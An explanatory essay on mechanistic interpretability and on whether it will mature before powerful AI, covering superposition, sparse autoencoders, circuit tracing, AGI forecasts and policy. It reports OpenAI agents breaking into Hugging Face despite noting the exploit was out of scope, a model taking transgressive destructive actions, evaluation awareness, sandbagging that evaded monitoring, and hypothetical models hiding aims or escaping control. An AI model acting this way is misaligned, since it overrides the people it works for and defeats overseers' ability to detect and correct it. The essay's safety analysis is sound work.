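# Will interpretability be solved before or after powerful AI, and what should policy do about it?

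## What interpretability is and how the question of timing arose

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the computation that turns an input into an output. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The question of timing comes from Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a race between interpretability research and the growing power of the models, and thought that policy could affect the outcome.

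### Why a trained model is opaque

Some older language software was easy to inspect because people wrote its contents by hand. The US policy group ARI gives the example of WordNet, a 1995 database of words, in *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025). WordNet links "car" to "automobile" because somebody entered the link, and anyone can look it up.

A language model's developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training algorithm. The algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the next token well. If "Austin" tends to follow "the capital of Texas is" in the text, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make that prediction more likely. No engineer enters the link between the two or decides which parameters will store it. According to Amodei, his co-founder Chris Olah, one of the first to study these mechanisms systematically, likes to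 say that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

Developers have complete access to the trained network. They can record every neuron (a small unit that does simple arithmetic), silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that developers know the mathematics exactly but still cannot tell why it produces the behaviour they observe.

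Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". The output would be the same whether the model got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or had memorised a similar sentence from its training text.

Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, can narrow this down. A tester could try dozens of obscure towns, and a good score would be evidence against memorisation. Asking the model how it got its answers is less useful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude adding 36 and 59. When researchers asked Claude for its method, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Inside the model, they found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough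 size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. They guess that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately. They needed white-box methods, which inspect a model's internals, to find the two paths.

Black-box work can reveal more than this example suggests. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from several laboratories point out that researchers discovered many of the best-known oddities of language models from behaviour alone. Written reasoning can also be frank. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that investigators found one agent had written that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that it should continue. A motive is harder to detect when a model's outputs and reasoning conceal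 it. Amodei compares relying on behaviour in such cases to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something but is plainly unreliable.

### Activations, features and superposition

The model first converts each token of the Dallas prompt into a long list of numbers, which successive layers then update. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons transform the information at each token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with every prompt, unlike the model's parameters, which are fixed after training. Finally, the model computes a score for every possible next token, and "Austin" scores highest. If the model does identify Texas as an intermediate step, some of the activations computed between reading "Dallas" and producing "Austin" must reflect it.

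It would be convenient for researchers if a language model represented Texas with a single neuron that fires for Texas and nothing else. Researchers had found such neurons in image models, including a car detector that drew on neurons detecting wheels in the lower part of the picture. Such neurons are rare in language models. For example, Anthropic found a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

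Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They proposed that each feature, a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise, is a direction in the space whose axes are the neurons. "Texas" would then be a particular mixture of many neurons, each of which also takes part in other mixtures. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A model can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons if it can tolerate some overlap between them, an arrangement called superposition.

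Overlapping features interfere with one another, and an experiment by Elhage and colleagues shows when the benefit of overlap outweighs the interference. They trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

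Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with the value 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31, where it should give 0, and a reading along either of the two far directions gives about −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes all four false readings, though it also reduces the true one to 0.69. This correction fails if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, because their false readings add up to 0.62 and the feature still seems to be present. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when most features are absent most of the time. That is plausible for language, since few sentences are about Texas and fewer are about both Texas and Korean grammar.

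Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how far this carries over to large models. A muddled neuron is also weak evidence of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that features at right angles to each other still produce muddled neurons if their directions do not line up with the neurons. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to limit the term to concepts that people already have, since a model might pick out some real structure, in protein chemistry for instance, that nobody yet understands.

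### Pulling the features apart

The main tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. It is a second, smaller network that they trained on 8 billion samples of the first one's activations. It rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)·*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)·*d*₂ + …

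Each *d* is the direction of a feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Training reduces both the error in rebuilding *x* and the sum of the *f* values. Reducing the sum pushes most *f* values to zero, so a few features have to account for each sample.

In the version that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the autoencoder decomposed the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The researchers did not specify the features in advance. They labelled each one after reading the passages on which it was active.

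*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted more than 30 million features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when Anthropic amplified that feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million features would cover only a small fraction of them.

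### The route from Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't show how they work together to produce an answer. To explain that, researchers need a circuit, a group of connected features that together carry out a step of the computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for a circuit behind the answer "Austin". They first built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the final word.

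The resulting graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features. Separately, "capital" features activated a group that promotes naming a capital. Both the "Texas" features and this group activated features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a mix of two-step reasoning and memory.

Because the graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by intervening in the real model:

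- When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly moved, and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave a word that was not a capital.
- When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

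The last result is the most telling. A memorised sentence about Dallas has no reason to produce the capital of California.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on another company's model, Llama 3.1 8B, using its ordinary neurons instead of an autoencoder. From 257 influential neurons they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups much like Anthropic's. Suppressing the "Texas" group again made the model name other states' capitals, and suppressing five of the six groups changed the answer. The Dallas circuit is therefore probably not an artefact of Anthropic's tools. The result also suggests that neurons are more useful as units of analysis than many people had assumed because of superposition.

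All this explains only one sentence. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those successes. Tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen add, in their section of the 2025 review from several laboratories, that a trace can show how the model reached Austin on this occasion but does not directly explain how models store facts in general.

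### What a probe can tell

When researchers want a method that takes less work than tracing a circuit, they often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one concept chosen in advance. To build a probe for Texas, they would label a few thousand prompts by whether Texas is involved and find the direction in the activations that best separates the two groups. A probe is quick to run, but unlike an autoencoder, it can't find concepts nobody thought of.

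A probe's result is also easy to over-read. The classifier may just have learned a list of Texan place names. Even when it has found something real, the model may not use it, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) warns. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and separated the features that feed a probe for toxic language from those that feed the choice of the next word. Removing the probe's features cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next word, while removing the other set changed the next word every time and left the score at 101.8. The split was less clean for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in a quarter of cases.

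Shi and colleagues therefore rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. To support a claim about what drives a model's behaviour, researchers need to intervene and measure a change in the output, as in the swap from Texas to California.

### Amodei's argument

The idea that looking inside models could make them safer is older than any of these results. In 2019, Evan Hubinger wrote up *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Amodei turned the idea into an argument about timing in his essay, published a few weeks after the Dallas result.

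Amodei traces many separate worries about AI to opacity. Developers who cannot see why a model acts cannot predict harmful actions or rule them out. Training might make a model tend to deceive, and behavioural tests are least suited to catching a deceptive model. Opacity also makes the danger hard to prove. In 2025 he knew of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions (the Hugging Face break-in came fifteen months later), and he could sympathise both with people who found the theoretical case compelling and with those who found it laughable.

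He extends the point to misuse. Testers find jailbreaks, the prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, only by chance. He says someone who could see inside the model might block them systematically, though this is the most speculative step in his argument. His commercial argument is firmer, because the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions and a lender cannot explain what an opaque model did.

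The work on features and circuits led Amodei to believe that an "MRI for AI" was within reach. Such a scan would have a high probability of revealing a model's tendency to lie or seek power, or its weakness to jailbreaks. He cited one practical trial, in which Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and asked several teams to find it. Some of the teams that succeeded had made good use of interpretability tools. He wanted to keep the scan separate from training, because a model trained against it may learn to pass without becoming any safer. Analyzing how a model handled one sentence about Dallas had taken a few hours, and checking a whole model is a far larger task, which Amodei called Herculean.

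Amodei worried that powerful AI might arrive before such a scan existed. He would bet on the scan within five to ten years, but he thought that powerful AI, his "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expected these systems to be central to the economy and national security and to act with great autonomy, and he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

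The last step is Amodei's view that people can't stop the progress of AI but can influence the order in which things get built: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He proposed that companies and scientists do more work on interpretability and that governments require AI companies to disclose their safety practices. He also proposed export controls on chips to China to give democracies a lead, part of which they could use to get interpretability ready.

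He wrote that the race between interpretability and powerful AI is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance improves the odds of finding a model's faults. This fits a little awkwardly with his closing talk of interpretability being "solved" before or after powerful AI. If each advance counts, it is better to ask how much researchers can see when powerful systems arrive than whether they have finished, and a policy that adds six months of progress has some value even if researchers never learn to scan a model completely.

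In 2025 Amodei doubted that companies could slow down for safety's sake, even within democratic countries, but he has since called for pacing. In a later essay, he worried that the first policy responses were at least a year behind the technology. By September 2026, according to VandeHei and Allen, every frontier laboratory had a team studying the insides of its models. They quote Hubinger, who now leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic: "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". He added that keeping up would take new techniques, such as interpretability.

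## Which milestones are compared, and when each is expected

The outcome of the race that Amodei described depends on which milestones are compared. By April 2025, interpretability tools had helped some teams find a flaw that Anthropic had planted in a model. Seventeen months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. If he is right, interpretability came first if the milestone is helping to find one flaw, but powerful AI came first if the milestone is explaining a whole model, because researchers have yet to explain even a small language model completely.

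### What would count as understanding a model

The lowest milestone is a partial tool that sometimes helps an investigator find or explain a fault. Such a tool may miss most faults, so finding none is weak evidence that a model has none. The exercise with the planted flaw reached this milestone. Google DeepMind has also released tools of this kind, which VandeHei and Allen describe as the largest open set so far. Researchers can use them to look for mismatches between the reasoning a model writes out and its internal state.

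Anthropic set itself a more demanding goal for 2027, which is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei did not say what "most" is a share of. If ten kinds of problem matter and are equally common, a tool that always catches six kinds and never catches the other four would fit the phrase, and so would a tool that catches every kind six times out of ten. Both miss 40% of problems, but the first is useless against deception if deception is one of the four kinds it never catches.

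Near-certain detection means a miss rate close to zero, even for a model that hides its aims. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden aim and the test never raises a false alarm. With a miss rate of 40%, 40 dangerous models pass along with the 900 others, so about one in 24 passing models is dangerous. With a miss rate of 1%, the figure is one in 901. A regulator might accept the lower risk but not the higher one. Amodei's "MRI for AI" falls somewhere between the 2027 goal and near-certain detection, since he asked for a "high probability" of finding a wide range of problems and gave no number. People disagree about whether near-certain detection is possible.

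The most demanding milestone is complete reverse engineering. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says the aim is to "fully understand how neural networks work", and acknowledges that some researchers have turned to more pragmatic approaches. The Manifold prediction market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* uses a more practical definition for a small OpenAI model from 2019. It counts the model as solved once researchers generally accept that they understand the majority of its computations, well enough to explain and predict its behaviour from its parts. Such a model could still contain something dangerous in the minority of computations that nobody understands, so meeting that definition doesn't guarantee near-certain detection.

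These milestones mean little unless they specify a model. Researchers could explain all of GPT-2 and still know little about GPT-6 Astra. Amodei wanted his MRI to work on "even very advanced AI", so the standard changes whenever a company releases a stronger model.

### What would count as powerful AI

Companies mostly talk about AGI, and they use the term loosely. At the Astra briefing, Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). The term once had legal force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer triggers anything in a contract. He left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

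A definition of AGI based on a benchmark score would also have to specify the test set-up. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, so whether it met a 90% threshold would depend on which set-up counted.

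Two founders of Google DeepMind have defined AGI more specifically. Demis Hassabis defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He proposes an "Einstein Test", in which a system that has learned only what people knew in 1911 has to come up with general relativity. Shane Legg separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. A system could easily be a minimal AGI and fail the Einstein Test.

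The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, defines its milestones by whether a company would rather rely on AI or on people. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

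Such a system might be excellent at AI research and mediocre at medicine or law. Lifland and colleagues therefore use a separate term, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, for AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is closest to this milestone.

Superintelligence is a more advanced milestone than AI that merely outperforms each expert. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, describes AI much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. The difference matters for interpretability because people might still be able to check the work of the less advanced AI and act on what they find, but would have little chance of correcting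 a mistake with AI as Christiano describes it.

### The gap in Amodei's own dates

Counting from April 2025, Amodei's estimate of five to ten years puts a mature MRI between April 2030 and April 2035. He wrote that powerful AI could arrive "as soon as 2026 or 2027", that is, between January 2026 and December 2027. The gap between the two is therefore at least about 2 years 4 months (end of 2027 to April 2030) and at most a little over 9 years (start of 2026 to April 2035).

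This arithmetic may take his dates more literally than he meant them. "As soon as" introduces the earliest date he considered plausible for powerful AI, whereas five to ten years is the period within which he would "bet strongly" on the MRI. Comparing an earliest plausible date with a confident bet makes the gap look larger than comparing central estimates would. The comparison is a reasonable way to plan for a bad case, but it does not show that powerful AI will probably arrive at least 2 years 4 months before the MRI.

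Others often drop this distinction when they repeat the numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* compares the five-to-ten-year estimate for interpretability with human-level AI arriving "by as early as 2027". It warns that policymakers will have to choose between deploying powerful but opaque systems and slowing down and falling behind. The memo attributes the interpretability estimate to "AI companies" but cites only Amodei for it, and it takes the AI date from the *AI 2027* team. Amodei's bet and another group's early date are a weak basis for forecasting a gap, but the policy dilemma is real if the gap is anywhere near that size.

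Anthropic's goal for 2027, tools that can reliably detect most problems, is a lower bar than the MRI expected in the 2030s. A tool can meet the goal with a substantial miss rate, and Amodei attached no condition about very advanced AI to it. The goal is also a target rather than a prediction, and companies often set targets they expect to miss. The two dates are consistent if finding most problems is much easier than finding nearly all of them. In that case, Anthropic could meet its goal in the same year that powerful AI arrives and still be several years short of a scan that anyone should rely on.

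Amodei hoped export controls would give democracies a lead of one or two years. Even if democracies used all of a two-year lead for interpretability, they would fall four months short of the smallest gap. His plan therefore also needs faster interpretability research, or AI that arrives later than the earliest dates he gave.

### Where the AI forecasts stand now

Forecasts of the AI milestones have mostly moved earlier. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, every forecast in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* had this milestone likely arriving in 2027. The update put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

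The main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

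They then tried several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

- Projecting the recent pace of progress forward in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty.
- Projecting Anthropic's figures for how much of its research and development AI has automated gave late 2027.
- Projecting the productivity gains that workers report gave mid-2028.
- Running their full model, and keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

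The methods share evidence, so they agree less strongly than dates within about a year and a half of one another would suggest. METR's estimate and the automation figures both concern a single company, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. Near the bottom of that range, the case for 2027 would be much weaker. The forecast also assumes that companies won't choose to slow down substantially, though Lifland and colleagues urge them to.

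Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year of November 2026 if developers do not slow down. That is a very high probability for something most researchers recently expected to be decades away.

Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). The Decoder reports that Legg, in an interview with Hannah Fry, gave even odds of the weaker minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's definition is closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI, so the two DeepMind co-founders may differ by several years on when a similar milestone will arrive.

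Older surveys of researchers give far later dates. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues when machines would outperform humans at every possible task without help. The respondents' combined estimate, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that science continued undisrupted. The 2047 estimate was 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey had given, which suggests that any single year's answer deserves little weight.

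### How well forecasters have done

Forecasts like these deserve some caution, and recent ones have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

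Forecasts about mathematics had some of the largest errors. In August 2025 or soon after, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, yet models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

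Todd blames part of his forecasting error on how he read test scores. When progress is steady, scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the first rise as equal to one from 10% to 12%. He also hesitated to assume that a speed-up in 2024 would last. Both mistakes lead forecasters to underestimate the pace of progress, and those who avoid them now may do better.

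Forecasters have not underestimated AI on every measure. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. AI has improved faster on tests than it has changed the economy, so anyone who defines powerful AI as AI that transforms the economy has less reason to expect it earlier.

As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. Amodei's dates for powerful AI can be tripled in the same way. The end of 2026 was 20 months away when he wrote, and tripling that gives April 2030, when his range for the MRI begins. The end of 2027 was 32 months away, and tripling that gives April 2033, well inside the range. Todd's rule comes from short-range claims and may not apply to longer ones. Still, modest overoptimism about AI would be enough to close the gap, if Amodei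 was not equally overoptimistic about interpretability.

### How little anyone has forecast about interpretability

Nobody has kept a comparable record of how accurate interpretability forecasts have been, and there are few forecasts to check. One comes from Eric Ho, who founded the interpretability company Goodfire. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* introduces him as predicting that researchers will "fully decode neural nets by 2028". That would put complete reverse engineering at least two years before Amodei's range for the much less ambitious MRI. Ho's company builds tools for this purpose, so he has a commercial reason to sound confident.

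Surveys touch on the subject only indirectly. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, only 5% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed believed that by 2028 leading models would truthfully explain their reasoning in ways people can understand. That forecast is pessimistic, but it is about models explaining themselves, and researchers might learn to detect a model's lies from its activations even if it never explains itself honestly. The respondents also answered before Anthropic had extracted millions of features from a commercial model.

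The questions on Manifold, where people bet play money, show how hard it is to define a milestone, even though prediction markets should be better at this because someone has to write down what would count. The GPT-2 question stood at 33% with very few traders. As a commenter pointed out, its title is about the percentage of the model that researchers understand today, but it resolves only once there is a consensus that they have solved all of it. The 33% is therefore of little use, because it could be an estimate of current knowledge or a bet on eventual success.

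Another market concerned a list of 200 open problems in interpretability that the researcher Neel Nanda proposed in December 2022. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved at 14%, or 28 problems, up from 12 problems in July 2023. Despite the title, a problem counted if the list recorded *any* existing work on it, so the increase shows that researchers took up more of the problems but not how many they solved.

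Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, asked on Manifold whether anyone will, by the end of 2026, find a pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. His example is a model that researchers had made to believe the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Finding how the model uses that fact to give directions from Berlin might count, but finding where it stores the fact would not, because programmers could write such facts into older AI systems by hand. The question separates locating familiar concepts from learning something new about how models think, but Yudkowsky settles it by his own judgement.

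Traders had similar trouble with the Manifold market *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs?* One commenter asked whether a module would count if it appeared only after a sparse autoencoder had separated the features, and whether a module that adds two weeks to a date would be complex enough.

None of these forecasts gives a date for reliable detection, the milestone that matters most for deciding whether to release a model. A usable forecasting question would specify the model, a test in which outsiders plant flaws that the testers don't know about, and a maximum miss rate. Until people bet on questions like that, Amodei's estimate of five to ten years remains the main one, and he heads a company that builds both the models and the interpretability tools.

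### Which is likely to come first

The likely orders below follow from these dates if nobody deliberately slows AI down and interpretability research continues at about its present pace.

| Interpretability milestone | AGI as companies use the word (declared by some in 2026; Hassabis expects it in 2028 or 2029) | AI that replaces the best AI researchers (likely in 2027) | AI that beats experts at virtually all tasks (35–65% before 2028) | Superintelligence (about 1 in 3 by November 2027) |
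|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful partial tools (in use by 2025) | Interpretability first | Interpretability first | Interpretability first | Interpretability first |
| Tools that reliably detect most problems (Anthropic's goal for 2027) | AI first if Brockman is right; interpretability first if Hassabis is right and Anthropic meets its goal | Too close to call | Too close to call | Interpretability first if Anthropic meets its goal |
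| Near-certain detection (2030–2035, if the MRI proves good enough) | AI first | AI first | AI first | Probably AI first |
| Complete reverse engineering (no sound forecast) | AI first | AI first | AI first | Probably AI first |

The entries for superintelligence are the least certain, because AI researchers good enough to build it might also speed up interpretability. The entries for near-certain detection are firmer, because they would reverse only if governments and companies delayed AI by years or interpretability matured years earlier than Amodei expected. Tools that detect most problems and powerful AI could both arrive in 2027, so a change of a few months in either date could decide which comes first.

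## Why the order would matter for safety

Amodei argues that solving interpretability before powerful AI arrives could make AI safer in several ways. These differ in how good interpretability tools would have to be and how soon people would need them.

### What people could do with an early solution

The most familiar use of interpretability is finding hidden aims before release. This depends on four premises: that training can give a model an aim its developers did not intend, that the model can behave well during testing, that the aim leaves a trace a tool can find, and that the company will withhold the model if the tool finds such an aim.

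The second premise has become easier to believe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour but did not treat them as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had only three days.

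Some of this awareness may never appear in writing. Anthropic used interpretability tools to review audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the model's internal state suggested that it believed it was being tested and that this belief influenced a real choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) cites these figures from Anthropic's own system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and complains that the company says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

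The third premise is weaker. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes a warning from Hubinger that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception, just as a factory cleaning robot need not have a plan for ending up in a jungle. The model might behave well around overseers because that generally works, and start planning only when it had a chance to seize power, so a scan before then would find no such planning. Testers could stage such a chance and scan the model as it responded, but they would have to fool a model that is good at recognising tests.

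A much weaker tool could help persuade people who doubt the danger, even if it missed many cases, because researchers need only one clear case that outsiders can check. Interpretability can also help show whether a model knew what it was doing, which is often unclear from behaviour alone. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and Anthropic's analyses of its internals indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive.

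Incidents can persuade people too. OpenAI imposed strict controls on its training and evaluations after the Hugging Face break-in. Interpretability would have the advantage of producing the evidence before a break-in happens.

Amodei also hopes that developers will treat models as doctors treat patients, with a scan, a treatment and another scan. The second scan matters because, once a developer has trained away the behaviour caused by a bad aim, the model will pass behavioural tests whether it has lost the aim or learned to hide it. If those two outcomes are equally likely, a model that passes the tests still has a 50% chance of having the aim. If it also passes a scan that misses 40% of surviving aims and gives no false alarms, the chance falls to 29%. With a miss rate of 1%, it falls to about 1%.

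The most demanding use of interpretability is deciding whether to let an AI build its successors. People who cannot check all of an AI's research have to trust the AI, and one with an unintended aim could pass that aim on. It could also sandbag, or deliberately do poor work, on the safety research that might expose it. Sandbagging is hard to tell from honest failure. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the first layer of the company's production monitoring caught almost none of the sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

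The decision to hand AI research over to AI may also come soonest. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. A company that hands over its research then would want near-certain detection, which on Amodei's estimate would come at least two years later.

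### Why a late solution may not make up for lost time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, from *Superintelligence* (2014), helps to show when lateness matters. People face a state risk for as long as some condition lasts, such as the risk of an asteroid strike while the planet has no defence against asteroids. They face a step risk once, at a transition. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

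Suppose opaque AI systems carry a 2% chance of catastrophe each year until interpretability removes the risk. If interpretability arrives five years after the systems do, the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Arriving after four years instead would lower the total by nearly two percentage points, and arriving after two years instead of three would lower it by about the same amount.

Suppose instead that the whole danger, say 10%, comes when people first give such systems real power. Interpretability can reduce that 10% if it is ready a month before then, but not if it is ready a month after, however good it is.

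That moment could be hard to reverse. A model with an unintended aim might copy itself out of its developers' reach or influence the training of the next model. Even if no model resisted, people would struggle to withdraw systems that had become as central to the economy as Amodei expects.

Powerful AI may not arrive at a single moment, though. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and announced its successor ten weeks later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If powerful AI arrives through many modest upgrades, developers can learn from small failures, and an interpretability tool that is too late for one model may be ready in time for the next. The risk would then depend more on how long this period lasts than on any single transition. This is reassuring only while people can recover from the failures, and nobody knows which upgrade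 would be the first they could not reverse.

Waiting to build powerful AI also carries risks. If it could help prevent pandemics or other disasters, a delay would leave people exposed to those dangers for longer.

Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They observe that responsible innovation efforts mostly focus on one technology at a time, although one technology can reduce the risk from another. They propose that governments change the relative timing of the two. A protective technology might replace the risky one, as low-emission energy replaces coal, or defend against its effects, or make it safer, as interpretability is meant to do for AI.

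On this principle, solving interpretability a year earlier changes the order as much as delaying powerful AI by a year, without prolonging the other dangers that AI might reduce. But the principle is useful only if people can tell which technologies are protective.

### Whether reading the chain of thought could fill the gap

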